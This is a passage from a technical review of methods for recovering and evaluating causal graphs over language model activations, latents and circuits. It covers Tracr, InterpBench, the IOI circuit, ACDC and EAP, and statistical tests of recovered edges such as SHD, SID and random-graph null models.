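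A further experiment uses the method to remove gender bias from a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. Profession and gender are correlated in the training data but balanced in the test data. The researchers select latents with the lasso, decide by hand which ones represent gender, and set those to zero. On Pythia-70M this raises accuracy from 61.9% to 90.5%, compared with 88.5% for the intervention-based method of Marks and colleagues. Retraining the classifier afterwards raises these accuracies to 94.2% and 93.1%, respectively. The method finds useful latents quickly, but it uses a single layer and no directed edges between latents, so Yin and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration of usefulness and not as a test of a circuit.

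### Arrows from one answer to the next

Time can also supply the order of the variables. Lee and colleagues let answers at one step influence only answers at the next, so every arrow runs from step t − 1 to step t. They put their 30 questions to twelve models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families and intervened on each of the twelve symptom latents in separate runs.

The arrows come from J-PCMCI+, the time-series algorithm of Günther and colleagues. For each latent at step t, the algorithm first narrows down the possible parents among the latents at the previous step. It then tests each remaining arrow i → j while conditioning on the other likely parents of j and on the likely parents of i one step earlier. Conditioning on both sets of parents prevents a latent's persistence from producing false arrows.

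Each test trains a small neural network to predict the two latents from the conditioning variables, then compares the prediction errors using distance correlation. This measure is zero only if two variables are independent, so it can also detect nonlinear relations. At a 1% significance level, with 144 possible arrows including those from a latent to itself, one would expect about 1.4 false arrows if there were no real effects.

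The researchers ran each of the twelve interventions ten times and used only the first 25 steps of each run, when the intervention was still active. They then drew one run per intervention at random, fitted a graph to those 12 × 25 = 300 steps, and repeated this 1,000 times. The final graph keeps the arrows that appear in at least 70% of the repetitions.

The resulting graph contains cycles, because guilt at one step can affect depressed mood at the next, which can affect guilt at the step after that. The graph is still a DAG when each latent at each step is a separate variable. In Qwen3-32B, the model reported in most detail, most arrows connect two depression latents or two mania latents. The few arrows between the two groups generally have small or negative effects. Larger models have denser graphs.

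After the intervention ended at step 25, many latents stayed active until step 50. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence of a self-sustaining cycle. This continued activity is also the study's strongest evidence of lasting influence, because it comes directly from an experiment and doesn't depend on the algorithm.

#### When one intervention moves two latents

They restrict the algorithm so that an intervention can directly affect only its own latent, which could create false arrows. They justify this by showing that increasing a latent's direction raises that latent, but this doesn't show that it leaves the others alone. A sentence that the model writes under an intervention on guilt may also sound sad, which would raise the measured value for depressed mood at that step.

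Suppose the intervention on guilt raises both guilt and depressed mood by two standard deviations at every step, no other intervention affects either, and nothing carries over from one step to the next. Across the twelve interventions, guilt at one step and depressed mood at the next have a correlation of 0.23. Conditioning on the earlier value of depressed mood only reduces it to 0.19. An ordinary correlation test at the 1% level would detect the remaining correlation in about three quarters of samples of this size. Since the restrictions rule out the true explanation, that the intervention raised both, the algorithm could draw an arrow from guilt to depressed mood instead.

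Allowing each intervention to affect every latent within the same step would address this. Another check would compare the arrows with the first few steps after an intervention begins, when a direct effect should appear immediately and a carried-over effect one step later. The existing runs are less suitable for this check because the researchers applied the intervention for three preparatory steps before recording began.

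#### Semantic coherence

A simpler explanation for the whole pattern is that the models see their previous answers and may just be staying consistent with them. If those answers describe feeling guilty and worthless, a coherent answer to "Are you generally sad and depressed?" is yes. The instructions make this more likely by stating that the model is capable of subjective experience.

In reply, Lee and colleagues ran a separate experiment. They showed the models earlier answers in which either one latent or several were active, with similar total activation, and then asked for normal and neutral responses. The models had more difficulty returning to normal when several latents had been active. Lee and colleagues argue that if the models were merely staying coherent, they should have had more difficulty after answers about a single symptom, because those answers are more coherent. Most models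 with fewer than 4 billion parameters did show that pattern, while larger ones showed the opposite.

The argument assumes that a single symptom is more coherent than several. But guilt, low self-esteem and pessimism together give a consistent picture of a depressed person, perhaps a more convincing one than 30 answers that all express guilt regardless of the question. The two sets of answers also differ in how many rewriting steps they went through, which was 25 or 50 for those with several active latents and one for those with a single active latent.

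Three of the larger models wrote all the earlier answers, and all twelve models then read those answers, so nine models were responding entirely to text from other models. Their difficulty in returning to normal shows that the text influences them, but semantic coherence would also predict this. This difficulty doesn't distinguish the text's influence from a network of causes among the twelve latents. Lee and colleagues concede that they have not cleanly ruled out every alternative.

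### Concepts that a model labels itself

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, learn a graph over concepts instead of activations. They ask a model to classify texts, propose concepts that distinguish the classes, and label each text for each concept. Each label lists the classes that the concept supports, according to the model. For example, a headache might count as evidence for both migraine and sinusitis but not for influenza. With three diseases, each concept has 2³ = 8 possible values. The graph connects these concepts with one another and with the model's final answer.

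Real texts cover few combinations of concepts, so the model also rewrites the texts. At each of 11 steps, it goes through the concepts one by one, tries to strengthen or weaken each concept's link with a class, and labels the result. The method keeps a new text if the target concept changed as intended and no more than one or two other concepts changed. If a rewrite fails, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts. An algorithm called σ-CG then uses independence tests to infer the graph, which may contain cycles.

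The rule for keeping texts could bias the graph. If a change in fever normally also changes the model's labels for chills, sweating and fatigue, the method rejects the natural rewrite because three other concepts changed, and keeps versions in which most of them stay the same. Concepts with many effects will then seem to have fewer or weaker ones. Each accepted text is also the starting point for the next, so the rows are not independent.

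Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested three models on disease diagnosis, film reviews and judging which of two answers is better. They had no known graph for comparison, so they checked whether each variable's parents predict it better than other sets of concepts do. For Gemini-2-Flash on disease diagnosis, the parents predicted the model's answer with 67% accuracy, compared with an average of 61% for the other sets and 33% for guessing. Across all models and tasks, the parents' advantage over the other sets ranged from 1 to 11 percentage points.

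The test is fairly easy to pass because it leaves out every set that contains all the parents, and its average includes sets with very few concepts. It also can't confirm the direction of an arrow, since effects also help to predict their causes. The researchers note a related limit, that the test covers only direct parents and not longer chains.

The graphs differed between models that used similar concepts, which could help someone choose between the models. But each model labels the concepts in response to one prompt and classifies the text in response to another, so it might label sensitivity to light as supporting migraine without having used that information in its diagnosis. Checking this would require examining the activations, for example by finding a direction for the concept and changing the activations along it while the model makes the diagnosis.

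## Where a reference graph comes from

Few of these studies had a reference graph to compare their recovered graphs with. The meaning of a match depends on where the reference came from. A researcher may have built it into the data, found it by experiment or taken it from experts. It may also be a simple baseline, in which case a recovered graph that only matches it contains nothing beyond the baseline.

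### Graphs known from construction

The reference graph for simulated data is known with certainty, because a researcher chooses a DAG, weights and noise, and generates the data from them. An algorithm that recovers the DAG works on data of that kind, but most of the simulations described so far used linear relations and independent noise, which activations don't have.

Compiled transformers are somewhat closer to real networks. *Tracr* presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The compiler converts the program into a graph of operations, then translates each operation on single tokens into an MLP and each operation that moves information between tokens into an attention head. It assigns these components to layers so that each operation comes after the ones it depends on. Each intermediate result gets its own directions in the residual stream, orthogonal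 to those of every other result.

One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. In the compiled model, the first MLP marks each x with a 1, and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks. The residual stream has 14 entries, 12 for the input and one for each of these two results. The remaining attention and MLP layers do nothing.

Even an edge that is known to exist can be hard to find. If each token is independently an x with some fixed probability, the mark on any one token has a correlation of 1/√i with the fraction at token i. This correlation is 0.5 at the fourth token and 0.1 at the hundredth, and 0.1 is too weak for the edge to be accepted under Gaussian BIC with 500 rows.

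Compiled models also look little like trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero and that no features share directions. An algorithm that does well on compiled models may depend on these properties.

Training an ordinary network on a task with a known formula doesn't solve the problem, because the network may compute the answer in some other way. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "(p and q) or r" for three true-or-false conditions. The formula "(p or r) and (q or r)" always gives the same answer, so accuracy can't show which one the network uses. To test the hypothesis that a certain layer-7 activation holds the final answer, they swapped that activation between inputs. The output changed as predicted for about 78% of pairs. Swaps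 worked when "p and q" had the same value for both inputs, and mostly failed otherwise. The hypothesis had left out "p and q" as an intermediate variable. A reference graph can likewise be right for most inputs and still lack a variable.

### Forcing a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by training networks to follow a circuit chosen in advance. Their benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a compiled program. For the last, it is a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers found in GPT-2 small.

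For each compiled model, they set up a new network with up to four heads per layer. They assign each component of the compiled model to a component in the same layer of the new network, which leaves some heads without a role. Training then uses pairs of inputs, b and s, and three losses:

- L₁ = Loss(H(b | do(V = V_s)), N(b | do(W = W_s)))
- L₂ = Loss(y_b, N(b | do(U = U_s)))
- L₃ = Loss(y_b, N(b))

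Here H is the compiled model, N is the new network and y_b is the correct output for b. V is a component of the compiled model, W is its counterpart in the new network, and U is a component with no role. The subscript s marks the value a component takes on input s.

L₁ trains W to play the role of V by requiring that swapping either one has the same effect on the output. L₃ trains the network to give correct outputs without interventions. An earlier method used only these two losses, which do not stop components without a role from affecting the output. Suppose the network should output 3x + 2, and W does so correctly, while two components without a role output x and −x. These cancel, so L₁ and L₃ are both zero, but swapping only one of the two changes the output, which L₂ penalises.

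Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until every swap on the validation inputs had the intended result. For most of the models they added later, they simultaneously swapped a random half of the components that had no role. Otherwise a network can learn backup behaviour, in which untouched components compensate for the one that changed.

The circuits are very small. The 16 main ones have 53 edges in total, and nine have only two each. A two-edge circuit can consist of one MLP between the input and the output. By comparison, a two-layer network with four heads and one MLP per layer has 54 possible edges, counting the input and output as nodes.

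The labels are not perfect either. In the input-copying task, at least one component of the labelled circuit has no measurable effect on the output, so an algorithm is penalised for correctly leaving it out. The labels also apply to whole heads and MLPs, and Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders because each model has too few features. Agreement with InterpBench therefore shows that a method can find a short path through a small network that performs one task. Gupta and colleagues reasonably treat the benchmark as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a large language model.

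### A circuit found by hand

Large models don't come with labelled circuits, so researchers have often taken their reference graphs from circuits that people worked out by experiment. The best-known is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task mentioned earlier. Given "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Anna".

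Kevin Wang and colleagues attributed this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In outline, some heads detect that "Tom" appears twice. Others carry that information to the last token, where they make a third group, the name movers, attend less to the repeated name. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

Gupta and colleagues checked this circuit on 10,000 prompts by swapping one component at a time. Swapping the median component in the circuit changed the answer on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 0.8% for the median component outside it. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Swapping the first MLP changed the answer on 99.9% of prompts, but Wang and colleagues did not study it. Evaluations that treat their circuit as the ground truth therefore count the first MLP as outside the circuit, and a method that correctly finds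 it important would lose points.

Because the effects are small, a missing edge in this reference is weak evidence that no influence exists. The small effects don't prove that the 26 heads are the wrong ones, since the backup heads mentioned earlier may hide larger effects. Agreement with the reference shows that a method finds roughly what careful researchers found, using similar experiments, on one type of sentence.

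The choice of reference can also change which method scores best. Two search methods, ACDC and subnetwork probing, had scored about equally against circuits found by hand, but ACDC was clearly better on InterpBench (p ≈ 0.0004).

### Testing edges one at a time

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by path patching, which measures the effect that one component has through a chosen route. To test an edge from head A to a later head C:

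1. Run the model on a normal prompt and an altered one, and save the output of every head.
2. Run the normal prompt again with A's output taken from the altered prompt and all other heads held at their normal outputs. Save the value that C would now compute.
3. Run the normal prompt once more with C set to that value, and measure the change in the model's answer.

Holding the other heads fixed stops A from affecting C through them. Wang and colleagues recomputed the MLPs in step 2, so in their version an edge between two heads includes any route through the MLPs between them. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and step 3 needs a separate run for each pair.

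ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), by Arthur Conmy and colleagues (2023), automates the search. It starts with the full computational graph and works backwards from the output. For each edge, it replaces the value passing along the edge with the value from an altered prompt. If the output changes by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. On GPT-2 small, this takes up to 32,491 runs, one for each edge.

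ACDC can miss important edges when they are redundant. If either of two edges is enough to produce the answer, removing the first changes nothing, so ACDC drops it. Removing the second would then stop the circuit from producing the answer, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit works but contains only one of two equally important edges, and the order of the search determines which one.

### Estimating effects from gradients

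Edge attribution patching (EAP), by Aaquib Syed and colleagues (2023), scores every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. The score of an edge from A to C is

(A_altered − A_normal) · ∂m/∂x_C,

where x_C is the input to C and m is a measure of the model's answer. The first factor is how much A's output would change, and the second is how strongly the answer responds to a small change in what C reads. Multiplying them assumes that the response to a large change is proportional to the response to a small one.

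This assumption can fail badly. Suppose the answer stays at 0 until an activation reaches 1 and then rises with a slope of 1. Changing the activation from 0 to 3 raises the answer by 2, but the slope at 0 is 0, so the gradient predicts no effect.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-ig) averages the gradient over several points between the normal and altered values. Marks and colleagues use the same idea for individual latents:

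effect ≈ (1/N) Σ_α ∇m(α a_normal + (1 − α) a_altered) · (a_altered − a_normal),

with N = 10 and α running from 0 to 0.9. In the example, seven of the ten points lie above 1, so the average slope is 0.7 and the estimate is 2.1, close to the true value of 2. The extra cost grows with N and with the number of components that have to run one after another.

Marks and colleagues found that the simple gradient was accurate for most latents but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. EAP did worst of the five methods that Gupta and colleagues compared on InterpBench. In a random comparison of scores from the 16 circuits, ACDC would beat EAP about 91% of the time. Gupta and colleagues found unusually small gradients in these networks, perhaps because the networks had been trained to perfect accuracy. EAP may therefore do better on ordinary models.

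ACDC and EAP-ig did not differ significantly (p = 0.099), and Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-ig is as good as ACDC. But 16 circuits are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

### Grammatical number in Pythia-70M

An intervention graph over latents is the closest match to what causal discovery on latents would produce. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, built one for how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs. Their sentences come in pairs such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". They first select latents whose values differ clearly between the two versions and whose gradients suggest an effect on the verb. To test an edge from latent A to latent C, they set A in the plural sentence to its value from the singular one and compute

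strength = [C(plural | do(A = A_singular)) − C(plural)] / [C(singular) − C(plural)].

A strength of 1 means that changing A alone moves C all the way to the value it has in the singular version of the sentence. They also run the test in the other direction and keep the edge if either strength exceeds 0.2. For example, one latent in the first MLP marks plural nouns, and another in the last attention layer promotes plural verbs. In sentences like "The dogs that the woman sees", the edge from the first latent to the second has a strength of 0.75.

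If A could also affect C through other latents in the graph, they patch A again while holding those latents at their normal values. If the strength then falls below 0.2, they delete the direct edge. Whether an edge counts as direct therefore depends on which other latents were selected.

The resulting graph includes a chain of two suppressive effects that would be hard to guess from correlations. A plural noun suppresses a latent on the following token. That latent would otherwise suppress a latent on the last token that promotes plural verbs.

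Two of their findings explain why a graph from observation and a graph from intervention could legitimately differ. In Pythia-70M, more latents mark plural nouns than influence the verb. An observational method would probably connect the ones that don't influence it too, because they vary with the others. Another latent reliably produced plural verbs when the researchers switched it on at the end of phrases like "The dogs that the woman sees". But recorded activations showed that this latent normally follows the number of the nearer noun ("woman"), so the model doesn't use it to make the verb agree with "dogs".

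The gradient filter also made mistakes. When the noun nearest the verb was the subject, it found only one of three plural-noun latents, although full patches confirmed that the other two also changed the verb. It missed important latents in the embedding layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, so Solinsky and Pakhomov tested every latent in those layers individually, 16,384 for Gemma and 32,768 for Llama. An intervention graph that starts with a gradient filter may therefore lack real edges, and a causal discovery algorithm that finds one of those edges would seem to be wrong.

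### Why two interventions can disagree

Every patch needs a replacement value, and the choice can decide the result. Gupta and colleagues tried three kinds on the same networks. The table gives the share of outputs that changed:

| Task and components | Value from another input | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting spam, components in the circuit | 100% | 22% | 0% |
| Comparing the shares of open and close tokens, median component outside the circuit | 0% | 0% | 75% |

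A component without a role may add the same constant to the residual stream on every input. Swapping in its output from another input then changes nothing, but setting its output to zero removes a constant that later components may rely on. Training penalised only the effects of such swaps, so it did not discourage this dependence.

Zero may be off-distribution, meaning the component never takes this value on real inputs. Training doesn't prepare a network for such a state, so a large effect may only show that the patch broke something. Patching in values from real inputs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the combination of values may still be impossible. For example, Solinsky and Pakhomov found two latents for plural nouns with almost identical edges. Setting one to "singular" while the other remains "plural" creates a state that real text would seldom produce.

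Patching many components at once can also give different results from patching them one at a time. In the 14 main InterpBench models that classify their input, replacing everything outside the circuit with average values left accuracy between 63% and 100%, although hardly any single replacement had an effect.

The direction of the patch matters too. In Gemma-2-2B, removing one plural latent from a plural noun moved the verb preference 34% of the way to singular, but adding it to a singular noun moved the preference only 3% of the way to plural. With a threshold of 20%, only the removal test would find an edge.

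Intervention graphs also need a control. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed latents one at a time from an attention head's query vector, 11.0% of the removals weakened an important edge by more than half. Removing random directions did so 11.6% of the time, which suggests that those latents had no special role.

Despite these problems, intervention graphs are the most relevant reference for a trained language model, because they record what changing an activation does. If a recovered edge also appears in an intervention graph, changing the first variable affects the second on the prompts and with the kind of patch used to build that graph. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity from the choice of replacement value by using several values and giving more weight to edges that appear with all of them.

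### What experts expect

In some fields, experts can say which links they expect. Clinicians, for example, might expect poor sleep to cause fatigue and guilt to go with depressed mood. A researcher could compare these expectations with arrows between symptom latents, such as those in Lee and colleagues' study.

Agreement with the clinicians' graph would be hard to interpret. People write about fatigue after describing bad nights, so the two appear together in the model's training text. Latents for sleep and fatigue could then be active in the same passages without affecting each other. An edge between them would match the clinicians' graph because the graph and the training text both reflect what people know about sleep. The match would be evidence that the model has learned human associations, but not that it has anything like the mechanism behind the symptoms in people.

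One control is to run the same algorithm on a table that records only which symptoms each text mentions. If it finds the same links, the activations have added nothing. Another is to run it on activations from an untrained network, since links that already appear there cannot come from anything the model learned. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that sparse autoencoders explained about as much of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations before the model was trained as after, and they attribute regularities in both to the statistics of the text.

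Disagreement with an expert graph is no easier to interpret than agreement, because expert graphs describe processes that take hours or weeks in a person, while arrows between latents describe steps in a computation. The arrow from eating to hunger in Yin and colleagues' graph illustrates this difference. Expert graphs are most useful for checking whether the latents have sensible labels.

### Baselines to beat

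A baseline graph is one a researcher can make without causal reasoning. The simplest baseline joins the most strongly correlated pairs of variables. For sparse latents, a researcher can instead measure how much more often two latents fire together than they would by chance.

Another baseline compares the latents' decoder directions, the vectors v_i in the autoencoder's formula. If these vectors all have length 1, the similarity of two latents is the dot product v_i · v_j. Near-copies of a latent in successive layers will usually have similar directions. Yin and colleagues mention a method by Daniil Laptev and colleagues (2025) that builds graphs from decoder weights without any data. Such a graph would probably contain much of the "-self" path that Yin and colleagues traced.

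A recovered graph should match a known or experimental reference better than a baseline that keeps the same number of edges by choosing the strongest correlations. Whether this is possible depends on the graph and the strength of its correlations. In a chain A → B → C → D where each neighbouring pair has a correlation of 0.7, the three strongest correlations are the three true edges, so causal discovery cannot improve on the baseline's skeleton. If the correlations along the chain are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, A and C correlate at 0.81, so the baseline includes a false edge between A and C and misses the true one between C and D. GES would find the right skeleton given enough data, because A and C are independent given B.

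Many real edges join strongly correlated variables, so a strong overlap between the recovered graph and a baseline is not an error. The edges on which the two graphs differ are the informative ones, and a researcher who can patch only some edges should test these first.

### Matching the level of the two graphs

A correct graph can differ from even a perfect reference when some variables were not measured. Suppose A affects C only through B, and the researcher measured only A and C. An arrow from A to C is then correct for the measured variables, because changing A changes C. But the reference graph for the full circuit contains only A → B and B → C, so a direct comparison would count the arrow as false.

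The remedy is to project the reference onto the measured variables before comparing. There are two rules:

- Draw X → Y if the full graph has a directed path from X to Y on which every variable in between is unmeasured.
- Draw X ↔ Y if an unmeasured variable affects both X and Y along directed paths on which every variable in between is unmeasured.

Consider a circuit with the edges A → B, B → C, B → D, D → E and C → E, in which only A, C and E are measured:

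| Pair | Full circuit | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | No edge | A → C, through B |
| A and E | No edge | A → E, through B and D |
| C and E | C → E | C → E and C ↔ E, because B affects both |

A recovered graph with the arrows A → C, A → E and C → E gets one of three right against the full circuit and all three right against the projection. Without the route through D, the arrow from A to E would be wrong against the projection too, because C is measured and the path through it does not justify a direct arrow.

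One graph may also divide the network more finely than the other. Gupta and colleagues tested methods that treat a head's query, key and value as separate nodes, while InterpBench labels whole heads, so they merged the three parts into one node in both graphs before comparing them. A graph over latents would need similar merging before anyone could compare it with a circuit of heads.

If the reference has edge strengths, any threshold should be applied after the projection. In a linear circuit, the effect along a path is the product of its weights, and the effects of parallel paths add. Two consecutive edges of 0.4 both pass a threshold of 0.2, but the effect along the path is only 0.16. Ten parallel two-step paths whose edges all have a weight of 0.17 have a total effect of 0.29, although each edge would fail the threshold.

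In a real network, an experimenter can measure a projected edge from A to C without knowing the route between them. They patch A, hold the other measured variables at their normal values, and check whether C changes. Solinsky and Pakhomov use essentially this test to decide whether to delete a direct edge.

Projection doesn't help if the reference is the whole computational graph. Nearly every component can reach nearly every later one, so the projection would join almost all pairs in different layers, and almost any arrow from an earlier layer to a later one would count as correct. For latents from a single layer, the projection has no single-headed arrows, because these latents can share causes but can't affect one another.

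GES cannot output double-headed edges, and this can force it to add other edges. Suppose the projection is A → C ↔ E ← F. No DAG with only these three connections makes both C and E colliders, so even with unlimited data GES would add an extra edge, such as A → E. To avoid counting such edges as errors, a researcher can generate a very large sample from the full reference graph, delete the unmeasured columns and run GES on the rest. The result is the best GES could do with those variables, and the researcher can compare the graph recovered from activations with both this result and the projection.

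## Testing recovered edges against chance and against the reference

Once the recovered graph and the reference cover the same variables, researchers still need to test whether the graphs agree more than chance would produce, and whether the recovered graph contains anything that the reference lacks. A result that is good on one test can be bad on the other. Full agreement is the best possible outcome if researchers built the reference into the network, but it is disappointing if the reference is only a simple baseline.

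### Measures of agreement

Consider 20 features, which form 190 pairs. The reference joins 30 of the pairs, the recovered graph joins 25, and the two graphs share 9 edges. The recovered graph therefore has 16 edges that the reference lacks, and it misses 21 of the reference's edges. Ignoring arrowheads, the usual measures are:

- precision, the share of recovered edges that are in the reference: 9/25 = 0.36;
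- recall, the share of reference edges that the algorithm found: 9/30 = 0.30;
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 9/(25 + 30) = 0.33;
- structural Hamming distance (SHD): 16 + 21 = 37.

When edges have arrowheads, SHD also adds one for each shared edge that points the wrong way. It weights every error equally, although some errors matter far more than others for predicting interventions. Structural intervention distance (SID), which Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2015, counts wrong predictions instead. For each ordered pair of variables X and Y, it checks whether adjusting for X's parents in the recovered graph correctly predicts how setting X affects Y. If Y is one of those parents, the predicted effect is zero.

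Suppose the reference is A → B → C. Adding an arrow from A to C raises SHD by one but leaves SID at zero, because all six predictions stay correct. Reversing A → B also raises SHD by one, but it raises SID by three, because the recovered graph wrongly implies that setting A changes neither B nor C and that setting B changes A.

SID is closer to what interpretability researchers want from a graph. But it requires the reference to be a DAG, so it doesn't apply to a projected reference with double-headed edges.

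### Scoring edges without arrowheads

GES returns a CPDAG, and there is no single right way to score an undirected edge where the reference has an arrow. Suppose GES directs five of the nine shared edges, four of them correctly, and leaves the other four undirected. SHD is 38 if the undirected edges don't count as errors and 42 if each counts as one.

When the reference is a DAG, a researcher can convert it to its CPDAG before comparing. The comparison then penalizes an undirected edge only if the data could have determined its direction. If the search used layer order, the conversion should use it too.

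Coin flips would get at least four of five edge directions right 19% of the time, so that score is weak evidence that a method can recover direction. If layer order supplied the directions, even a perfect score is no evidence of this. It is safest to test the skeleton first and report directions separately.

For a CPDAG, SID has a range of values across the DAGs in the equivalence class. If the truth is A → B → C and GES returns A — B — C, SID ranges from 0 to 6, which covers every possible value.

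### Nine shared edges against chance

If someone placed 25 edges at random among the 190 pairs, the number of edges shared with the reference would follow a hypergeometric distribution. This is the distribution for drawing 25 balls without replacement from an urn of 30 white and 160 blue ones:

P(X = k) = C(30, k) C(160, 25 − k) / C(190, 25),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The mean is 25 × 30/190 = 3.95, and the standard deviation is

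√(25 × (30/190) × (160/190) × (165/189)) = 1.70.

The probability of nine or more shared edges arising by chance is 0.0065, or about 1 in 150. It is 0.024 for eight or more and 0.072 for seven or more, so passing a test at the 5% level requires at least eight shared edges.

Petersen (2024), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, proposes this as a general test for recovered skeletons. The calculation is the same as in a one-sided Fisher's exact test. She calls the random graphs negative controls, by analogy with the untreated plot in a fertiliser trial. Studies usually compare a new algorithm with older ones, but this comparison cannot show whether any of them works.

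Random guessing has an expected precision equal to the density of the reference, here 30/190 = 0.16, and an expected recall equal to the density of the recovered graph, 25/190 = 0.13. Precision and recall therefore mean little without the densities. In Petersen's example, the true graph joins eight of the ten pairs among five variables, and random graphs with seven edges have a median precision of 0.86 and a median recall of 0.75. Guessing more edges raises expected recall without lowering expected precision, so under random guessing F1 is highest for a graph that joins every pair.

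Her simulations show how this can affect the assessment of a real algorithm. She ran PC on 400 rows of linear Gaussian data from graphs of ten variables:

| True edges (of 45 pairs) | Precision, PC | Precision, random | SHD, PC | SHD, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 10.1 | 21.3 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 27.3 | 31.2 |

PC's precision is almost the same in both rows, but in the denser graphs it is much closer to guessing. A random graph matched or beat PC's SHD in 0.2% of the sparse datasets and 20% of the dense ones. Petersen treats these shares as p-values. They compare single runs, so the 20% does not mean that PC's average advantage could be luck. (As printed, her formula counts the datasets in which PC did at least as well, but her reported values fit the description here.)

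Measures of direction were much noisier. Even in the sparse graphs, where PC directed 90% of its arrows correctly compared with 52% for random graphs, a random graph did as well as PC in 27% of datasets.

### Comparison with an empty graph

The recovered graph in the example beats chance, but its SHD of 37 is worse than the 30 of a graph with no edges at all. Random graphs with 25 edges would average 47.1, so the two results don't contradict each other. The difference between the recovered and empty graphs follows from the definition:

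SHD(empty) − SHD(recovered) = correct edges − false edges.

Ignoring direction, a graph has a lower SHD than the empty graph only if more than half of its edges are correct. Of the recovered edges, 36% are correct, which is more than twice the rate for random edges, but adding one still raises SHD on average. The edges might satisfy a researcher who plans to test each one by patching, but they are not accurate enough to publish as a map of the network.

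The same thing happens with real data. Petersen reanalyses a study of 3,145 Danish men that used a version of PC with time order to look for causes of depression and heart disease. Experts drew 30 edges among the 22 variables, and the researchers tuned the algorithm to return 30 too. The two graphs shared ten edges. If the algorithm's edges had been placed at random, the probability of sharing at least ten would be 0.002. Ignoring direction, the SHD from the expert graph is 40, compared with 30 for an empty graph.

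She compares five algorithms with random graphs that have the same number of edges, using the protein signalling data from several earlier examples. Her reference graph has 20 edges.

| Algorithm | Edges returned | SHD | Mean SHD of random graphs | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 24 | 23 | 31.5 | 0.001 |
| NOTEARS | 16 | 22 | 27.1 | 0.050 |
| LiNGAM (relies on non-Gaussian noise) | 33 | 30 | 34.4 | 0.083 |
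| GES | 30 | 30 | 34.2 | 0.114 |
| BOSS (searches over orders of the variables) | 32 | 35 | 35.2 | 0.510 |

An empty graph would have an SHD of 20, which is lower than that of all five methods. NOTEARS has the lowest SHD of the five mainly because it returned the fewest edges, while PC is the furthest from chance. GES is not clearly better than guessing, although this is a single dataset that does not suit its Gaussian score.

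A fixed cut-off for SHD is therefore unreliable. Mechanistic Validity's *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)*, an undated guide to applying these algorithms to transformer components, treats an SHD below 5 as recovery of the circuit. By that rule, an algorithm that returned no edges would pass on all nine of InterpBench's two-edge circuits.

CircuitLasso and EAP-ig both beat an empty graph on the 16 main synthetic circuits, by about one edge per circuit. The error rates that Yin and colleagues report imply a mean SHD of about 3.04 for EAP, which is barely better than the 3.31 for an empty graph, because EAP returned about 18 correct edges and 14 false ones across all 16 circuits.

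More test cases would help, but they are hard to make. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 programs to the benchmark and succeeded with eight. For 21 of the others, the trained transformer did not reproduce the program's behaviour on held-out inputs, and the remaining program took too long to compile. The benchmark therefore covers only the kinds of program that a transformer can learn to reproduce with its training method.

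### What the random graphs should preserve

Beating random placement is weak evidence because a recovered graph can match the reference through structure that anyone could guess. An extreme case is a star, where one of the 20 features has an edge to each of the other 19. If the reference and the recovered graph are both stars with the same centre, they share all 19 edges. Placing 19 edges at random would produce this match less than once in 10²⁵ attempts. But shuffling the labels of the recovered graph, which keeps its shape, would produce it once in 20, because only the choice of centre matters.

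A stricter null model keeps each feature's number of edges (its degree) fixed. The usual method is to pick two edges, A–B and C–D, replace them with A–D and C–B if neither is already there, and repeat many times. For the star, no other graph has the same degrees, so the match has a p-value of 1. The match shows only that both graphs give the same feature many edges. This can happen among latents because statistical tests have more power for latents that fire often, so those latents tend to have more edges in any graph.

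Layer order also creates agreement. Suppose the 20 features come from four layers, five from each. There are 40 pairs within layers, 75 in neighbouring layers, 50 two layers apart and 25 three layers apart. The reference and the recovered graph both mostly join neighbouring layers, with 24, 5 and 1 edges at the three distances in the reference and 20, 4 and 1 in the recovered graph. Neither has edges within a layer. The same nine shared edges then look less and less impressive as the null model becomes stricter:

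| Where the random edges may go | Expected shared edges | Standard deviation | Probability of nine or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 190 pairs | 3.95 | 1.70 | 0.0065 |
| Only between layers | 5.00 | 1.83 | 0.032 |
| Same number at each layer distance | 6.84 | 1.90 | 0.19 |

In the last row, most of the agreement arises because both graphs connect neighbouring layers. An algorithm could produce that much agreement without learning anything about particular features.

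InterpBench's smallest circuits raise the same problem. The two-layer network described earlier has 54 possible edges, so two edges chosen at random would match a two-edge circuit once in 1,431 attempts on average. But if the circuit is known to run from the input through one component to the output, there are only ten possibilities, and guessing at random on nine such circuits would produce about one perfect match.

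A practical choice for latents is to shuffle labels only within layers. This preserves the shape of the graph and the layers that each edge joins, and it never produces an arrow from a later layer to an earlier one. Five features in each of four layers allow about 207 million such shuffles, so a random sample has to do:

p = (1 + shuffles that share at least as many edges) / (1 + all shuffles).

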